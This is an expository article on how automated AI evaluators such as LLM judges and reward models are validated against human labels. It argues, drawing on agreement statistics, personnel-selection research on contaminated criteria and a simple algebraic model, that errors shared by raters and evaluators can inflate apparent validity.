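# Validating automated AI evaluators against human labels that share their information

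## How automated evaluators are checked against human labels

Automated evaluators are programs that score or rank the outputs of AI systems. Developers use them to compare models, choose among candidate answers and train models, because human judgment is slow and expensive. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experts took more than an hour on average to grade one comparison. Before relying on an evaluator, researchers usually compare its scores with human labels for the same outputs and treat high agreement as evidence that the scores are valid. But the human raters and the evaluator typically work from the same text and instructions and lack the same facts, so some of their agreement may come from shared mistakes.

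An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and described its usual forms. The judge may read a question with two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, or it may score a single answer. For questions with a known solution, the prompt can include a reference answer.

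A reward model scores an output with a single number. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, developers train it on pairs of outputs in which a person, or sometimes another program, has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training fits the scores to a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that output A beats output B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r$ is the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model's errors can therefore affect the behavior of a language model trained on its scores.

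The use of LLM judges has grown faster than the practice of checking them against human judgments. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. The share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation had fallen to 43% by 2025. Of the 679 surveyed papers that used an LLM judge, 254 explicitly compared it with human judgments.

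### A typical validation study

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI responses, checks its LLM judge against human labels in a study of typical size and design. Six annotators, in three pairs, each decided whether 30 model responses committed a particular violation from a rubric. Both members of a pair labeled the same 30 responses, and the LLM judge labeled all 90. The judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9%. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

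Reward models are checked the same way, but the measure is called accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score, with half credit for equal scores. When people made the choices, this accuracy is the model's percent agreement with them.

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers work with LLM judges and found that the process typically ends with correlating the judge's scores with some reference. They point out that this covers only one aspect of validity, whether the scores correspond to whichever reference the researchers chose.

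### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sources give the same verdict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, gives the full table for an LLM judge and human annotators who both marked answers as correct or incorrect (the totals are added here):

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
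| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the annotators agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of answers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each verdict is, because a judge that marked every answer correct would agree with the annotators 72% of the time.

Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this. The formula is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two unrelated sources would reach if they gave each verdict as often as these two did. Here $p_e$ is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 0.553, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of zero. The correction does not always lower the figure much. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has 96.2% agreement between its automated grader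 and human raters, 57.6% expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.911.

When ratings lie on a scale, researchers more often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their rank orders. If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the Pearson correlation in the table is about 0.76. A constant difference between scores does not affect correlation, so a judge that scored every answer one point below the human rating would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

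None of these numbers has an obvious passing mark, so most studies compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Zheng and colleagues did this with answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. In GDPval, where experts ranked deliverables without being told who or what had produced them, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

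Comparing an automated judge with an average of human ratings can make the judge look better than it is. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) correlated a judge's ratings with the average of three human ratings and found higher agreement than between individual annotators. The paper attributes this to averaging, which smooths out individual noise and so helps any rater who is compared with the average. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) give human raters the same advantage by comparing each one with the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the judges that the original studies had reported as best all fell below this human baseline overall.

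### Raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of these statistics, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. The judges came from nine providers and included leading models as of April 2026. The comparison used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which consists of chosen and rejected responses.

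On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, with agreement of 80 to 85% and kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. If a third of verdicts would match by chance, as they assume for MT-Bench's three options, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest, because their raw figure leaves ties out while their kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues had measured for GPT-4. By this estimate, ties account for about 20 points of the gap and chance for about 17.

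Ties lower automated judges' agreement with human labels because the judges seldom declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a GPT-4.1 judge called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, so nearly every tie declared by a person became a disagreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties, raw agreement and kappa differed by about 10 points on average, roughly the gap that correcting for chance alone would produce.

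Judges that agree with people's preferences about equally well can differ greatly in how well they recognize a correct answer. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the kappas of all 21 judges lay within 13.5 points of each other. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness, they spread over 60 points. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, so the labels may not explain the whole contrast.

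Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it picked the answer in a given position at a rate 19 percentage points away from the even split expected of an unbiased judge. Repeating the run would not have revealed this bias, because the errors were systematic.

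### An answer that the rater and the judge both approve

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to back up a small database. The answer is clear, well organized and confident, but it falsely claims that the backup tool encrypts its files by default. A human rater finds the answer helpful and plausible and approves it. An LLM judge using the same rubric approves it too. Neither has run the tool, so neither catches the error, and the validation study records their verdicts as an agreement.

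Psychologists who study hiring tests call the score being tested the predictor and the measure they check it against the criterion. Here, the predictor is the judge's verdict and the criterion is the human label. The correlation between the two is the validity coefficient. The verdict and the label are both distinct from the target quality, which is what the evaluator is meant to measure. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, argue that defining the target is the hardest and most important part of assessing validity, and note that users can be satisfied with incorrect answers.

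If the target quality in the backup case is correctness, the human label, a careless approval, has two faults. It varies with fluency and confidence, which are not part of correctness. Variation from outside the target is called criterion contamination. The label also does not reflect whether the encryption claim is true, and leaving out part of the target in this way is called criterion deficiency.

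Experiments in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the case is realistic, at least for LLM judges. Zhu and colleagues measured how often LLM raters who had accepted a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem rejected it after reading the model's written reasoning. For one model, Tulu3.1-8B, the rate fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after a round of preference training. They suspect that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing. Their evidence about people is weaker. Nineteen students judged answers to competition problems with 83.6% accuracy when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning, a small difference on only 40 items.

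Whether human error inflates agreement depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and 40 contain a false claim. A rater and a judge both approve the 60 correct answers, and each also approves 20 of the false ones, so each is right about 80 answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will on average approve 10 of the same false answers and disagree about 20 answers. Agreement is then 80% and kappa is 0.375. If both instead approve the same 20 false answers because those are fluent, each is still right about 80 answers, but agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, the same figures that a rater and a judge who made no mistakes would produce.

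Random noise, such as a slip of attention or a misread line, therefore lowers agreement and makes a good judge look worse than it is, while shared error can make a poor judge look better. The usual remedies address only noise. Averaging over more raters cancels individual slips, but if all the raters believe the encryption claim, the average retains that error. Kappa removes only the agreement expected from how often each source approves, so it doesn't remove the extra agreement produced by the 20 common mistakes. Correlations have the same problem, because part of a correlation can come from influences on both scores other than the target quality.

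*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states that if researchers treat the human label as the truth, the error rates they estimate for a judge describe how often it disagrees with the annotator rather than how often it is wrong. The paper shows how to recover the judge's real error rates when those of the annotators are known. The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that the judge's verdict and the human label are unrelated once the correctness of the answer is fixed. The backup case breaks that assumption because the judge and the annotator both tend to approve false answers that are fluent.

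Thomas and colleagues describe the same pattern in web search. A measure of relevance may agree with users' clicks because both depend on whether the search terms appear in a page's title. Both could fail to track relevance, and their agreement would not reveal the failure.

Agreement is spurious to the extent that it comes from influences other than the stated target quality. If the target is correctness, the joint approval of the backup answer is spurious. Some researchers instead take human judgment itself as the target. If the aim is to predict which answers people will like on first reading, the judge predicted correctly when it approved the backup answer.

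## What personnel selection learned about contaminated criteria

Employers faced this problem decades before automated evaluators existed. To check whether a hiring test works, a psychologist typically gives it to applicants and, after those hired have worked for a while, correlates their scores with their supervisors' ratings. But the ratings are judgments that can reflect favoritism or ignorance as well as job performance, so a test can correlate with them partly because it predicts whom supervisors favor. Psychologists use the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of finding a sound measure to check tests against.

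### Criteria that stand in for the real goal

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces used tests to select pilots, navigators, bombardiers and gunners. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) is the program's volume on research methods. It distinguishes the ultimate criterion, which is the final goal of selection or training, from the substitutes that researchers can obtain. For a bombardier, the ultimate criterion was dropping bombs accurately on the target in combat. Researchers could rarely measure that, so they relied on graduation from flight school, gunnery scores or officers' ratings. Thorndike counted even ratings made in the combat theater as substitutes, because the aim was to find men who would perform well, regardless of what their superiors thought of them.

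*The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) points out that psychologists can check a test against a criterion but generally have nothing to check the criterion against. They have to use what they know about the job to argue that the criterion is relevant.

Thorndike considered relevance more important than reliability, which is the consistency of a measure from one occasion or rater to the next. An unreliable criterion weakens every correlation, but researchers can partly compensate by studying more people. A consistent but irrelevant influence on the criterion is worse because it can create a correlation. Thorndike's example was a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school but is useless for choosing combat gunners.

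The program's own figures suggest that reliability can be a misleading guide to the quality of a criterion. In one study, examiners' ratings of student pilots, summed over several check flights, had a reliability of about .80. The distance by which bombardiers missed their targets was an objective record, but its median reliability from mission to mission was only .08, partly because the result depended on the pilot as much as on the bombardier. But Thorndike warned that agreement between raters at the same station might reflect a man's reputation there, since the raters could confer and had heard the same opinions. Overall ratings also depended on traits that the raters considered unimportant. Instructors of airplane commanders ranked likeableness least important of about ten traits, but it correlated more highly than any other with their overall ratings.

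### Brogden and Taylor's four kinds of bias

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, observed that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but had given little systematic thought to constructing criteria. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists the four kinds of bias in their classification (the examples here are added):

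- Criterion deficiency is the omission of relevant elements. A rating of nurses might cover their record-keeping but not their care of patients.
- Criterion contamination is the presence of extraneous elements, such as the supervisor's liking for a nurse.
- Criterion scale unit bias means that equal steps on the scale do not stand for equal differences in performance. Moving from 2 to 3 might take far more improvement than moving from 3 to 4.
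- Criterion distortion is a wrong weighting of the elements in a combined score, for instance counting punctuality as heavily as clinical skill.

Criterion contamination is most directly relevant to shared error. Its effect on how good a test looks depends on whether the test responds to the same contaminant, so contamination doesn't always make a test look better.

An extension of Thorndike's gunnery example shows why. Suppose that grades in gunnery school depend half on shooting and half on written exams, and that exam scores are unrelated to shooting skill. A test of hand-eye coordination predicts the shooting half of the grade, but the written half varies for reasons unrelated to coordination, so the test correlates less with the grades than it would with shooting alone. A vocabulary test predicts the written half and would have no correlation with shooting, so its whole correlation with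 the grades is spurious if the target is shooting skill. A researcher who compared the two tests by their correlations with the grades might well keep the vocabulary test, even though only the coordination test predicts shooting.

Gottfredson, citing Brogden and Taylor, writes that bias in the criterion that is unrelated to all the tests in a battery does not change which of them a researcher will select, because it lowers their coefficients in the same proportion. Bias that correlates with some of the tests affects both the selection and the weight each test receives. Gottfredson adds that researchers seldom know which kind of bias they have, or whether they have much bias at all. They cannot determine either from the validity coefficient itself.

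### Supervisors who know the test result

In direct contamination, the most obvious kind, the person supplying the criterion knows the predictor's result. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the employee's decisions.

Many psychologists suspected that direct contamination inflated the validity of assessment centers. In an assessment center, candidates, usually for management jobs, work through exercises such as a simulated in-tray or a group discussion. Trained assessors observe them and then agree on an overall rating. Companies often use these ratings to decide on promotions, so the managers who later evaluate a candidate may well know the rating.

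Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues (1987), in *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity*, tested this suspicion by combining 107 validity coefficients from 50 studies. The coefficients varied widely and averaged .29 when weighted by sample size. Gaugler and colleagues then corrected for unreliable criteria and for range restriction, which is the loss of correlation that occurs when a study includes only people who passed the selection and who therefore differ less than the original applicants did. The corrected mean was .37. Results differed by criterion:

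| Criterion | Coefficients | Mean before correction | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of potential | 13 | .40 | .53 |
| Ratings of job performance | 44 | .25 | .36 |
| Career advancement (promotions, salary) | 33 | .30 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 8 | .30 | .35 |
| Ratings on the assessment center's own dimensions | 9 | .22 | .33 |

The correction for unreliability treats inconsistency in ratings as random noise and divides the whole correlation by a number smaller than one. If part of that correlation comes from a bias that assessors and supervisors share, the correction enlarges that spurious part too.

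To test for direct contamination, Gaugler and colleagues judged how far knowledge of the assessment results could have affected the criterion behind each coefficient. They saw no plausible threat for 50 coefficients, minor problems for 25 and a plausible threat for another 25. For five, they thought contamination could explain most of the result. If supervisors' knowledge inflated validity, the coefficients with more contamination should have been higher, but the correlation between contamination and validity was −.07, not significantly different from zero. A comparison of study designs also showed little sign of inflation. The corrected mean validity was .36 in experiments where the organization made no use of the assessments, and .39 in studies where candidates received feedback on their results.

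This is good evidence that direct contamination was not the main source of assessment centers' validity. Supervisors' knowledge of the results varied across studies, and validity did not rise with it. A small effect remains possible, because the 95% confidence interval around −.07 runs from about −.26 to .12 if the 105 coefficients are treated as independent. The ratings of contamination also depended on what the original researchers had reported, which was often incomplete. The one exception to the pattern was that when the criterion was a rating of potential, validities were higher in studies that gave candidates feedback. That comparison rests on only a dozen coefficients, but it matters because assessment centers appeared to be most valid for ratings of potential.

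### A shared idea of a good manager

A supervisor who has never seen an assessment result can still share the assessors' biases. Klimoski and Strickland raised this possibility in a 1977 paper on whether assessment centers were valid or "merely prescient". According to Gaugler and colleagues, the two suggested that assessors intuitively grasp what their organization values in promotions and are good at predicting who will get ahead. An assessment center could then forecast careers accurately without measuring how well anyone would do the job.

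The meta-analysis supports this argument only in part. Assessment centers did predict ratings of potential better than ratings of performance, as Klimoski and Strickland would expect. But if assessors are mainly good at foreseeing promotions, their ratings should also predict career advancement better than performance, and the corrected means for those two criteria were the same. The comparison is rough, because Gaugler and colleagues assumed that records of advancement were perfectly reliable and so made no upward correction for unreliability in them. The uncorrected means were .30 for advancement and .25 for performance. Gaugler and colleagues also cite two studies from the 1980s in which assessment centers predicted progress but not performance. The high figure for potential also has a more innocent possible explanation, which is that many assessment centers exist to identify management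 potential, so the assessors and the supervisors may simply have been judging the same quality.

Gaugler and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could have missed a subtler kind of contamination. Assessors are usually managers themselves, and they may share a prototype of "a good manager" with the people who later supply ratings or decide on promotions. If both groups believe that a good manager speaks confidently and takes charge of meetings, a candidate who does so will impress the assessors and, years later, a supervisor who knows nothing of the assessment, even if the candidate's team achieves no more than any other.

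The correlation of −.07 does not test this possibility, because Gaugler and colleagues coded whether supervisors might know the results, and a shared prototype requires no such knowledge. The prototype could raise validity as much in the 50 cases without a plausible threat as in the others, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it. To detect it, researchers would need assessors who do not share the prototype, or a criterion that does not depend on it.

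One comparison in the meta-analysis comes close to meeting the first condition. Some assessment centers used psychologists instead of managers as assessors, and the psychologists' ratings had higher validity. If validity came mainly from a prototype that managers share, the managers' ratings should have had higher validity. But the evidence is thin, because psychologists supplied only 10 of the 76 coefficients, and none of those 10 used ratings of job performance as the criterion. The difference may therefore partly reflect what the two groups were predicting. Psychologists might also be more accurate judges, by enough to make up for lacking the managers' prototype.

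Later research has lowered the estimate of validity but has not settled where that validity comes from. In *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson (2007) combined 27 newer coefficients covering 5,850 people and found a mean of .17 before correction and .28 afterward, compared with .25 and .36 for performance ratings in the earlier meta-analysis. They suspect that companies had begun to screen candidates more heavily before sending them to an expensive assessment center, which would leave less variation to predict. They also cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues that found validities between .25 and .39 for six separate dimensions, such as communication and problem solving. Hermelin and colleagues accepted only supervisors' ratings as a criterion and excluded objective measures of performance,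 so a prototype shared by assessors and supervisors could have inflated their estimate as easily as the earlier one.

### Liking and other influences on ratings

Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, measured four possible contaminants of performance ratings that had served as the criterion for an employment test: how much supervisors liked an employee, what they had expected of the employee's qualifications, whether the two belonged to the same ethnic group, and sex. Liking had a very large association with the ratings, independent of the employee's ability.

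The other influences changed over time or did not appear. Supervisors' expectations correlated with the ratings they gave after one month but not with those they gave after five. Ethnicity made no difference at one month, but by five months supervisors were giving higher ratings to subordinates of their own ethnic group. Waiting longer to collect ratings would therefore have removed the influence of expectations but introduced ethnic bias. Lefkowitz and Battista found no evidence of sex bias.

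When Lefkowitz and Battista statistically controlled for these influences, their estimates of the test's validity fell substantially. Under Brogden and Taylor's rule, removing a contaminant unrelated to test scores should have raised the estimates by reducing noise in the criterion. The drop therefore suggests that people with higher test scores also tended to benefit from the bias in the ratings.

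Controlling for liking may also remove part of the real difference in performance, because supervisors may like some employees for working well. Taking ability into account does not fully solve this, since equally able people can differ in how well they work. The corrected estimate could therefore be too low, just as the uncorrected one could be too high.

### The US military's hands-on job tests

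A more expensive remedy is to replace the ratings. In the 1980s, the US armed services developed new measures of job performance in their Job Performance Measurement Project. They had usually validated their main aptitude battery, ten written tests for recruits, against performance in military training. Training grades also came largely from written tests, so a recruit who was good at written tests had an advantage on both the predictor and the criterion.

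The project's benchmark was a hands-on test, in which service members performed tasks from their jobs while an examiner scored them. Marine riflemen, for example, navigated across land, gave first aid and fired live ammunition. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) reviews the results, which let researchers compare several criteria for the same jobs.

Supervisors' and colleagues' ratings were poor substitutes for the hands-on tests. Across nine Army specialties, ratings of job performance correlated with hands-on scores at only .18 to .28, while written tests of job knowledge correlated at .35 to .57. The raters may still have been accurate, since the National Research Council notes that ratings may capture effort, leadership and discipline, which a hands-on test leaves out. But an employer who wants to know whether a test predicts technical skill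 would learn little from validating it against such ratings.

Written job-knowledge tests have a different weakness as a criterion. The aptitude battery is also a written test, so anything that helps people on written tests in general will raise the correlation between the two. Consistent with this, aptitude scores predicted the job-knowledge tests better than they predicted hands-on performance in all 13 Army and Marine Corps specialties with both measures. Shared format may not be the only reason. Hands-on scores may have been less reliable, which would lower their correlations with everything, and learning facts about a job may depend more on the abilities the battery measures.

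The choice of criterion also affected which aptitudes looked most useful. For Marine riflemen, verbal, quantitative and technical aptitude predicted scores on the written job-knowledge test about equally well, with verbal very slightly ahead. Technical aptitude was the best predictor of hands-on performance, but a recruiter who relied on the written test would have had little reason to favor it over the other two.

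Still, the services had evidence that their aptitude tests predicted more than performance on other written tests. A general score from the battery correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 specialties for which the services reported results. The median correlation was .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction.

Hands-on tests were not a perfect criterion either. They can cover only a small part of a job, and irrelevant characteristics of the person being tested may influence examiners. Some of the riflemen's tasks also gave inconsistent results. When the same people repeated a test, the reliability was .73 for land navigation but only .20 for one of the machine-gun tasks. Someone also had to decide how much each task should count. General aptitude correlated at .51 with land navigation and at .13 with live rifle fire, so giving more weight to navigation would have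 made the aptitude battery look more valid. Brogden and Taylor classed incorrect weighting of this kind as criterion distortion.

### Counterparts in evaluator validation

Most parts of a personnel validation study have a counterpart in the studies that check automated evaluators:

| Personnel selection | Validation of automated evaluators |
|---|---|
| Employee | AI output, such as an answer or a program |
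| Predictor: hiring test or assessment-center rating | Predictor: LLM judge's verdict or reward model's score |
| Criterion: supervisor's rating | Criterion: human label |
| Ultimate criterion: performance on the job | Target quality, such as correctness or usefulness |
| Supervisor knows the test result | Human rater has seen the evaluator's verdict |
| Assessors and supervisors share an idea of a good manager | Evaluator and raters respond to the same cues, such as length or a confident tone |
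| Aptitude test and job-knowledge test are both written tests | Evaluator and raters use the same text and rubric |
| Hands-on job test | Running the code or checking a claim against the facts |

The parallel has limits. A supervisor usually watches an employee for months and sees missed deadlines, complaints and other things that no test covers. A person who labels an AI answer often has only the text, so the rater and the evaluator may share more errors than a supervisor and an assessor do. The meta-analysis of assessment centers also offers little reassurance about raters who can see an LLM judge's verdict, because supervisors who knew an assessment result had much other evidence about the person, while a rater may have little besides the answer and the verdict.

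In other respects, AI researchers have an easier task. An employer normally observes the job performance only of the people it hired, and a high assessment can change that performance by leading to better assignments. An answer stays the same after an evaluator scores it, so researchers can test its claims and give it to new raters who have not seen the score. They can also include answers that the evaluator rejected.

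The analogy is weakest for reward models. Psychologists usually write a hiring test before they have any ratings of the people who will take it, so the test and the supervisors share a bias only if the test happens to respond to whatever the supervisors favor. Developers train a reward model on human preferences and often check it against the same kind of label. If the raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, training will push the model to score confident answers higher. Testing the model on new pairs of answers labeled by similar raters won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same preference. A model that had not learned the preference would get a lower accuracy.

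The closest equivalent to a reward model in personnel selection is a battery of tests whose weights psychologists have fitted to supervisors' ratings. Gottfredson's point about biased weights applies directly to such a battery. She also describes how a measure can deteriorate once people have a stake in the result. She cites a finding that scores on the same performance measure were sometimes uncorrelated when collected first for research and then for appraisal. A badly weighted battery can only select among the people who apply, whereas training a language model on a reward model's scores can also make the features that raters wrongly favored more common in its output.

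## How shared information inflates an agreement figure

A little algebra shows how much a shared influence can add to agreement. Suppose that every answer in a validation study has an evaluator's score J, a human label H and a target quality T that nobody can observe. Let S be another property of the answers, one that affects both J and H but has no correlation with T. In the backup example, S might be the fluency of the writing. If a researcher standardizes all four, which means rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is

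$$J = aT + bS + e_J \qquad\qquad H = cT + dS + e_H$$

The numbers a and b measure how strongly the evaluator's score depends on T and S, and c and d do the same for the human label. The last terms are random errors, unrelated to each other or to T and S. When scores are standardized, a is also the correlation between J and T, which is the evaluator's true validity, and c is likewise the human label's true validity.

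The correlation between two standardized scores is the average of their product. Multiplying the two equations gives $acT^2$, $bdS^2$ and several products of unrelated quantities. $T^2$ and $S^2$ each average 1 and the other products average zero, so

$$\text{corr}(J,H) = ac + bd$$

The term ac is the agreement that comes from the target quality, and bd is the shared-source correlation.

If an evaluator has a = .5 and b = .6, and a human label has c = .6 and d = .5, their correlation is .30 + .30 = .60, and half of it is spurious. A validation study would report a validity coefficient of .60, but the evaluator's true validity is .50.

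Without the shared influence, the study would have reported only .30, because the human label is an imperfect measure of T. The reported figure exceeds the true validity only when bd is larger than a(1 − c). A shared influence can also lower agreement. If people rate short answers higher and the evaluator rates long ones higher, b and d have opposite signs, so bd is negative.

The distortion matters most when a researcher uses agreement to choose an evaluator. With the same human labels, three evaluators might compare as follows:

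| Evaluator | True validity (a) | Dependence on S (b) | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .60 | .60 |
| B | .40 | .80 | .64 |
| C | .70 | 0 | .42 |

The researcher would choose B, the least valid of the three, and reject C, the most valid. Thorndike's vocabulary test for gunners could win a comparison in the same way.

### One correlation, many explanations

An agreement of .60 doesn't reveal which of these situations a researcher is in. An evaluator with a validity of .75 and a human label with a validity of .80 also correlate at .60 if they share nothing but the target quality:

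| | a | b | c | d | ac | bd | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half spurious | .50 | .60 | .60 | .50 | .30 | .30 | .60 |
| Entirely valid | .75 | 0 | .80 | 0 | .60 | 0 | .60 |
| Entirely spurious | 0 | .75 | 0 | .80 | 0 | .60 | .60 |

The study gives only one number, but the model has four unknowns. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of .60 more precise but would not show which row of the table is correct. T and S are also interchangeable in the equation, and one of them is the target only because the researcher set out to measure it.

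Even when we know how good the human labels are, the agreement figure only loosely constrains the evaluator's validity. The three correlations among J, H and T have to be compatible with each other, so the evaluator's validity, a, must lie within $\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-c^2)}$ of $rc$, where r is the agreement and c is the validity of the labels. With r = .60 and c = .60, a could be anything from −.28 to 1.00. With the same agreement and excellent labels (c = .90), it could still be anything from .19 to .89.

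*JABER* (2026), a quality-control procedure for data annotation, jointly estimates whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent bias, as judgments come in. Agreement can therefore raise the estimated probability of either one. Adding more measures can sometimes separate the two, but only if the shared influence affects the measures unequally. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proves that if a bias affects every LLM judge and every reference measure equally, the statistics will count it as quality.

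### Correcting for noisy raters

Researchers often correct for random error in human ratings, as Gaugler and colleagues did for assessment centers. The correction comes from psychology's classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus noise. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states that no predictor can correlate with a noisy measure more highly than the square root of the measure's reliability. Dividing a correlation by this limit, called the noise ceiling, estimates what the correlation would be with noise-free ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe a street looks correlated with human ratings at .262. The noise ceiling was .737, so the corrected correlation was .262/.737, or .355.

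In the half-spurious case above, this correction makes the error larger. Researchers usually estimate reliability from how well raters agree with one another. Two human raters who both depend on T at .6 and on S at .5 correlate at .36 + .25 = .61. Dividing the original .60 by the square root of .61 gives .77, which is even further from the true validity of .50.

The correction gives the right estimate of how well the evaluator would agree with the average of an unlimited number of such raters. Averaging removes the raters' random errors and makes the label more valid, raising c from .60 to .77 (which matches the corrected agreement only by coincidence). But it also raises the label's dependence on S from .50 to .64, so half of the corrected correlation is still spurious. Averaging any number of these raters gives a label no more valid than the average of about 2.6 raters who have the same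 individual validity but unrelated errors.

Ratings can therefore be highly reliable and still share a large bias. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated scoring of second-language speech, pairs of human raters correlated at only .39 on average when judging fluency. The average of all 80 raters still had a reliability of .979, which means that another 80 similar raters would give nearly the same averages, including any bias that all the raters shared.

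Comparing the evaluator with a human baseline has the same weakness. In the example, the evaluator's validity is .50 and the human raters' is .60, but a researcher might conclude that the evaluator is about as good as a human rater because it agrees with a person at .60 and two people agree at .61. Evaluator B would seem better than a person because it agrees with people at .64, even though its validity is only .40.

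*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a case in which checking the reliability of human ratings would not have revealed that a judge's agreement with them depended on who the raters were. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. One LLM judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at .43 to .61 and with the crowdworkers' at .03 to .07. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since their combined ratings were reliable, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. Someone who only corrected for noise would accept both groups as sound standards. The comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the quality of the summaries, and the judge's higher agreement with the experts could reflect better judgment, shared biases or both.

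### Reliability statistics for the judge alone

Researchers also compute reliability statistics from an LLM judge's verdicts without human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that three of these statistics cannot separate the judge's accuracy from the properties of the answers it graded. To test this, Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, and so knew which of ten checklist points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the points it found. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

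One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for error-free verdicts, so a KR-20 of .52 here doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

The algebra supports Zhu's wider claim about KR-20. Zhu's simulations vary how widely the answers differ in quality (the spread) and how often the judge errs (e). Because the judge's errors are random in these simulations, KR-20 depends only on the spread multiplied by 1 − 2e. A spread of 0.6 with 10% errors and a spread of 0.8 with 20% errors both give a product of 0.48, so the expected KR-20 is about .45 in both cases, although the second judge errs twice as often. With the error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the spread moved KR-20 from .01 to .68.

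The near-perfect match between .5223 and .5231 is weaker evidence, as Zhu acknowledges. The usable answers came from only 13 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.073 to .074. Random errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered KR-20 to about .47, but the judge's real errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which kept it at .52. Errors that occur together can make one judge's verdicts look more consistent, much as shared errors raise the agreement between two raters.

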